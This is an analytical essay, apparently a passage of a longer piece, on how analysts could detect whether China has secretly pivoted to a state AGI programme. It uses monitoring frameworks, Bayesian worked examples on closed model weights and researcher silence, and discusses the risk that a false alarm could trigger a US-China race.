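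JPMorganChase proposes a broader framework for watching the competition, with seven dimensions: policy, hardware, models and software, finance, socioeconomics, energy, and military and security. For most of these, it lists a few leading indicators, which change before the results do. They include whether Chinese factories can increase production of advanced chips without the best foreign machines, for hardware, and delays to data centres and cuts to companies' investment plans, for finance.

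The framework is better for judging who is likely to lead than for detecting a Chinese decision. China is adding power stations whether or not it wants AGI, so rapid growth in electricity supply is weak evidence of a pivot. The framework is most useful here for showing that its dimensions affect one another. A new data centre needs chips, power, money and customers. If one grew without customers while businesses elsewhere lost access to chips, the two changes together would be stronger evidence of a pivot than either alone. The bank also advises companies to decide in advance what would count as a major change in each dimension, which makes it harder to explain away bad news or panic over a headline.

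CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, along with important performance thresholds for frontier models. This would help analysts judge what China could do. But inputs such as chips can double without anyone having decided to pursue AGI, and a model can cross a threshold because a private company found a better method. To detect a pivot, analysts would also have to track how China divides its inputs among uses, such as whether two million chips are serving hospitals or training one model.

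### What closing a model's weights would show

A leading Chinese laboratory that has always published its best model's weights might keep the next one private because it wants to charge for access, because officials fear that criminals would use the model for hacking, or because the state has begun a pivot and wants to keep the model from the Americans. JPMorganChase cites money, safety and strategic value as reasons why Chinese companies were already releasing models more cautiously in May 2026, and says the companies may also have become more confident in their own abilities.

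Bayes' rule shows how much such a sign should change an observer's mind. It multiplies the odds of a pivot before the sign by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the sign is with a pivot than without one:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign with a pivot ÷ chance of the sign without one)

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an observer starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a pivot has begun, which is odds of 1 to 9. If it has, there is an 80 per cent chance that the laboratory closes its weights. If it hasn't, there is a 25 per cent chance that the laboratory closes them for profit and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that it does so for security. The chance of at least one of these is

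1 − (0.75 × 0.80) = 40 per cent.

The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 40 = 2, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18 per cent. The observer should take a pivot more seriously but still think it unlikely. When a laboratory closed its weights, the reason would usually be profit or security.

How the laboratory closed the model would help show whether China had pivoted. A company that wanted profit would sell access. Officials worried about hacking would probably let trusted organisations use the model and release a weakened version later. A model that nobody outside the laboratory could use, even for a high price, would be much harder to explain without a pivot. If the chance of this were 40 per cent with a pivot and 5 per cent without one, the likelihood ratio would be 8, and the same observer should raise their probability of a pivot from 10 to 47 per cent.

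It would also matter whether officials or a company decided to stop open releases. In August, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presented the open release of Kimi K3 as part of China's contribution to AI governance. Officials would lose some prestige if they ordered companies to stop such releases, so an order would be stronger evidence of a pivot than one company's commercial choice. However, a security scare could also lead officials to give that order.

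Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs can overstate the evidence for a pivot, because the signs may share a cause. A security scare, for example, could lead Beijing to close models, restrict researchers' travel and censor technical papers in the same month. Treating those three responses as independent evidence would make a pivot look far more certain than it was.

### How a secret programme could go unnoticed

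China has hidden large strategic projects before. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk says some scientists on its nuclear and satellite programmes could not speak publicly about their work for decades. Under Mao's "Third Front" policy, the state built secret cities in the remote west to protect its defence industry. Zhang thinks a frontier model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not what type of chips it contains or how heavily they are being used. Many companies are building data centres, so a secret system could be hidden among ordinary ones.

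A national champion could also conceal a pivot by continuing its public work. In ChinaTalk's scenario in which the state keeps a model for itself, Zhipu continues to release consumer products and open research while a separate part of the company works for the government. Researchers on the secret side have to give up their passports, and regulators recruit top researchers from other laboratories for what they call "national development consultation".

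Zhang thinks the hardest part of a pivot to hide would be the researchers working on it. China has few star AI researchers, many have worked abroad, and they know one another. If a dozen of them stopped publishing, missed the usual conferences and became hard to reach, former colleagues in other countries would notice. Analysts could look for this by tracking names on papers, although researchers might also go quiet because their company wanted to protect its methods.

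A larger programme would also be harder to keep secret, because companies that lost chips to it would have to explain to customers and shareholders why their services had become slower or more expensive. Beijing could avoid this by using idle or newly made chips, but the programme would then be smaller or start later.

The absence of a report is stronger evidence against a pivot when outsiders would be more likely to detect one. If outsiders would detect a large transfer of chips in 60 per cent of pivots, and would wrongly report one 2 per cent of the time when there was no pivot, the observer who starts at 10 per cent would lower that probability to about 4 per cent when no report appears. If Beijing could hide nine pivots out of ten, the probability would fall only to about 9 per cent. The lack of a visible transfer in 2026 is therefore good evidence against a very large programme but poor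 evidence against a small one.

### How a false alarm could start a race

An American government that feared missing a pivot might react to weak signs, and by reacting mistakenly it could cause the pivot it feared. Suppose Washington took closed weights as proof of a Chinese AGI programme and began a crash programme in response. Beijing would find that trigger the hardest to dismiss. If it then pivoted, American officials would think they had been right, even though their own decision had caused the pivot.

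Believing that time is short makes such mistakes more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imagined AGI race with China. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. These procedures are slow partly because they give people a chance to object to bad evidence.

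A mistake could have very serious consequences. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study, has said that American agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including military strikes on data centres. Setting a standard before a crisis could prevent a hasty decision, provided the standard required evidence that profit or ordinary security policy could not easily explain. In the worked example, a government that acted on closed weights alone would be wrong more than four times out of five.

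The two governments could also ask each other about their intentions. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that they planned another exchange about AI's risks and benefits by November. The incident channel could help explain an accident, but it is less useful for judging intentions, because Beijing would deny having a secret programme whether or not it had one. A denial would be more credible if Beijing also did something hard to fake, such as letting leading researchers keep travelling and publishing, or letting foreign experts see how a large data centre used its chips. Beijing would have reason to refuse such a visit even if it had no secret programme, because the visitors might learn how few good chips it had.
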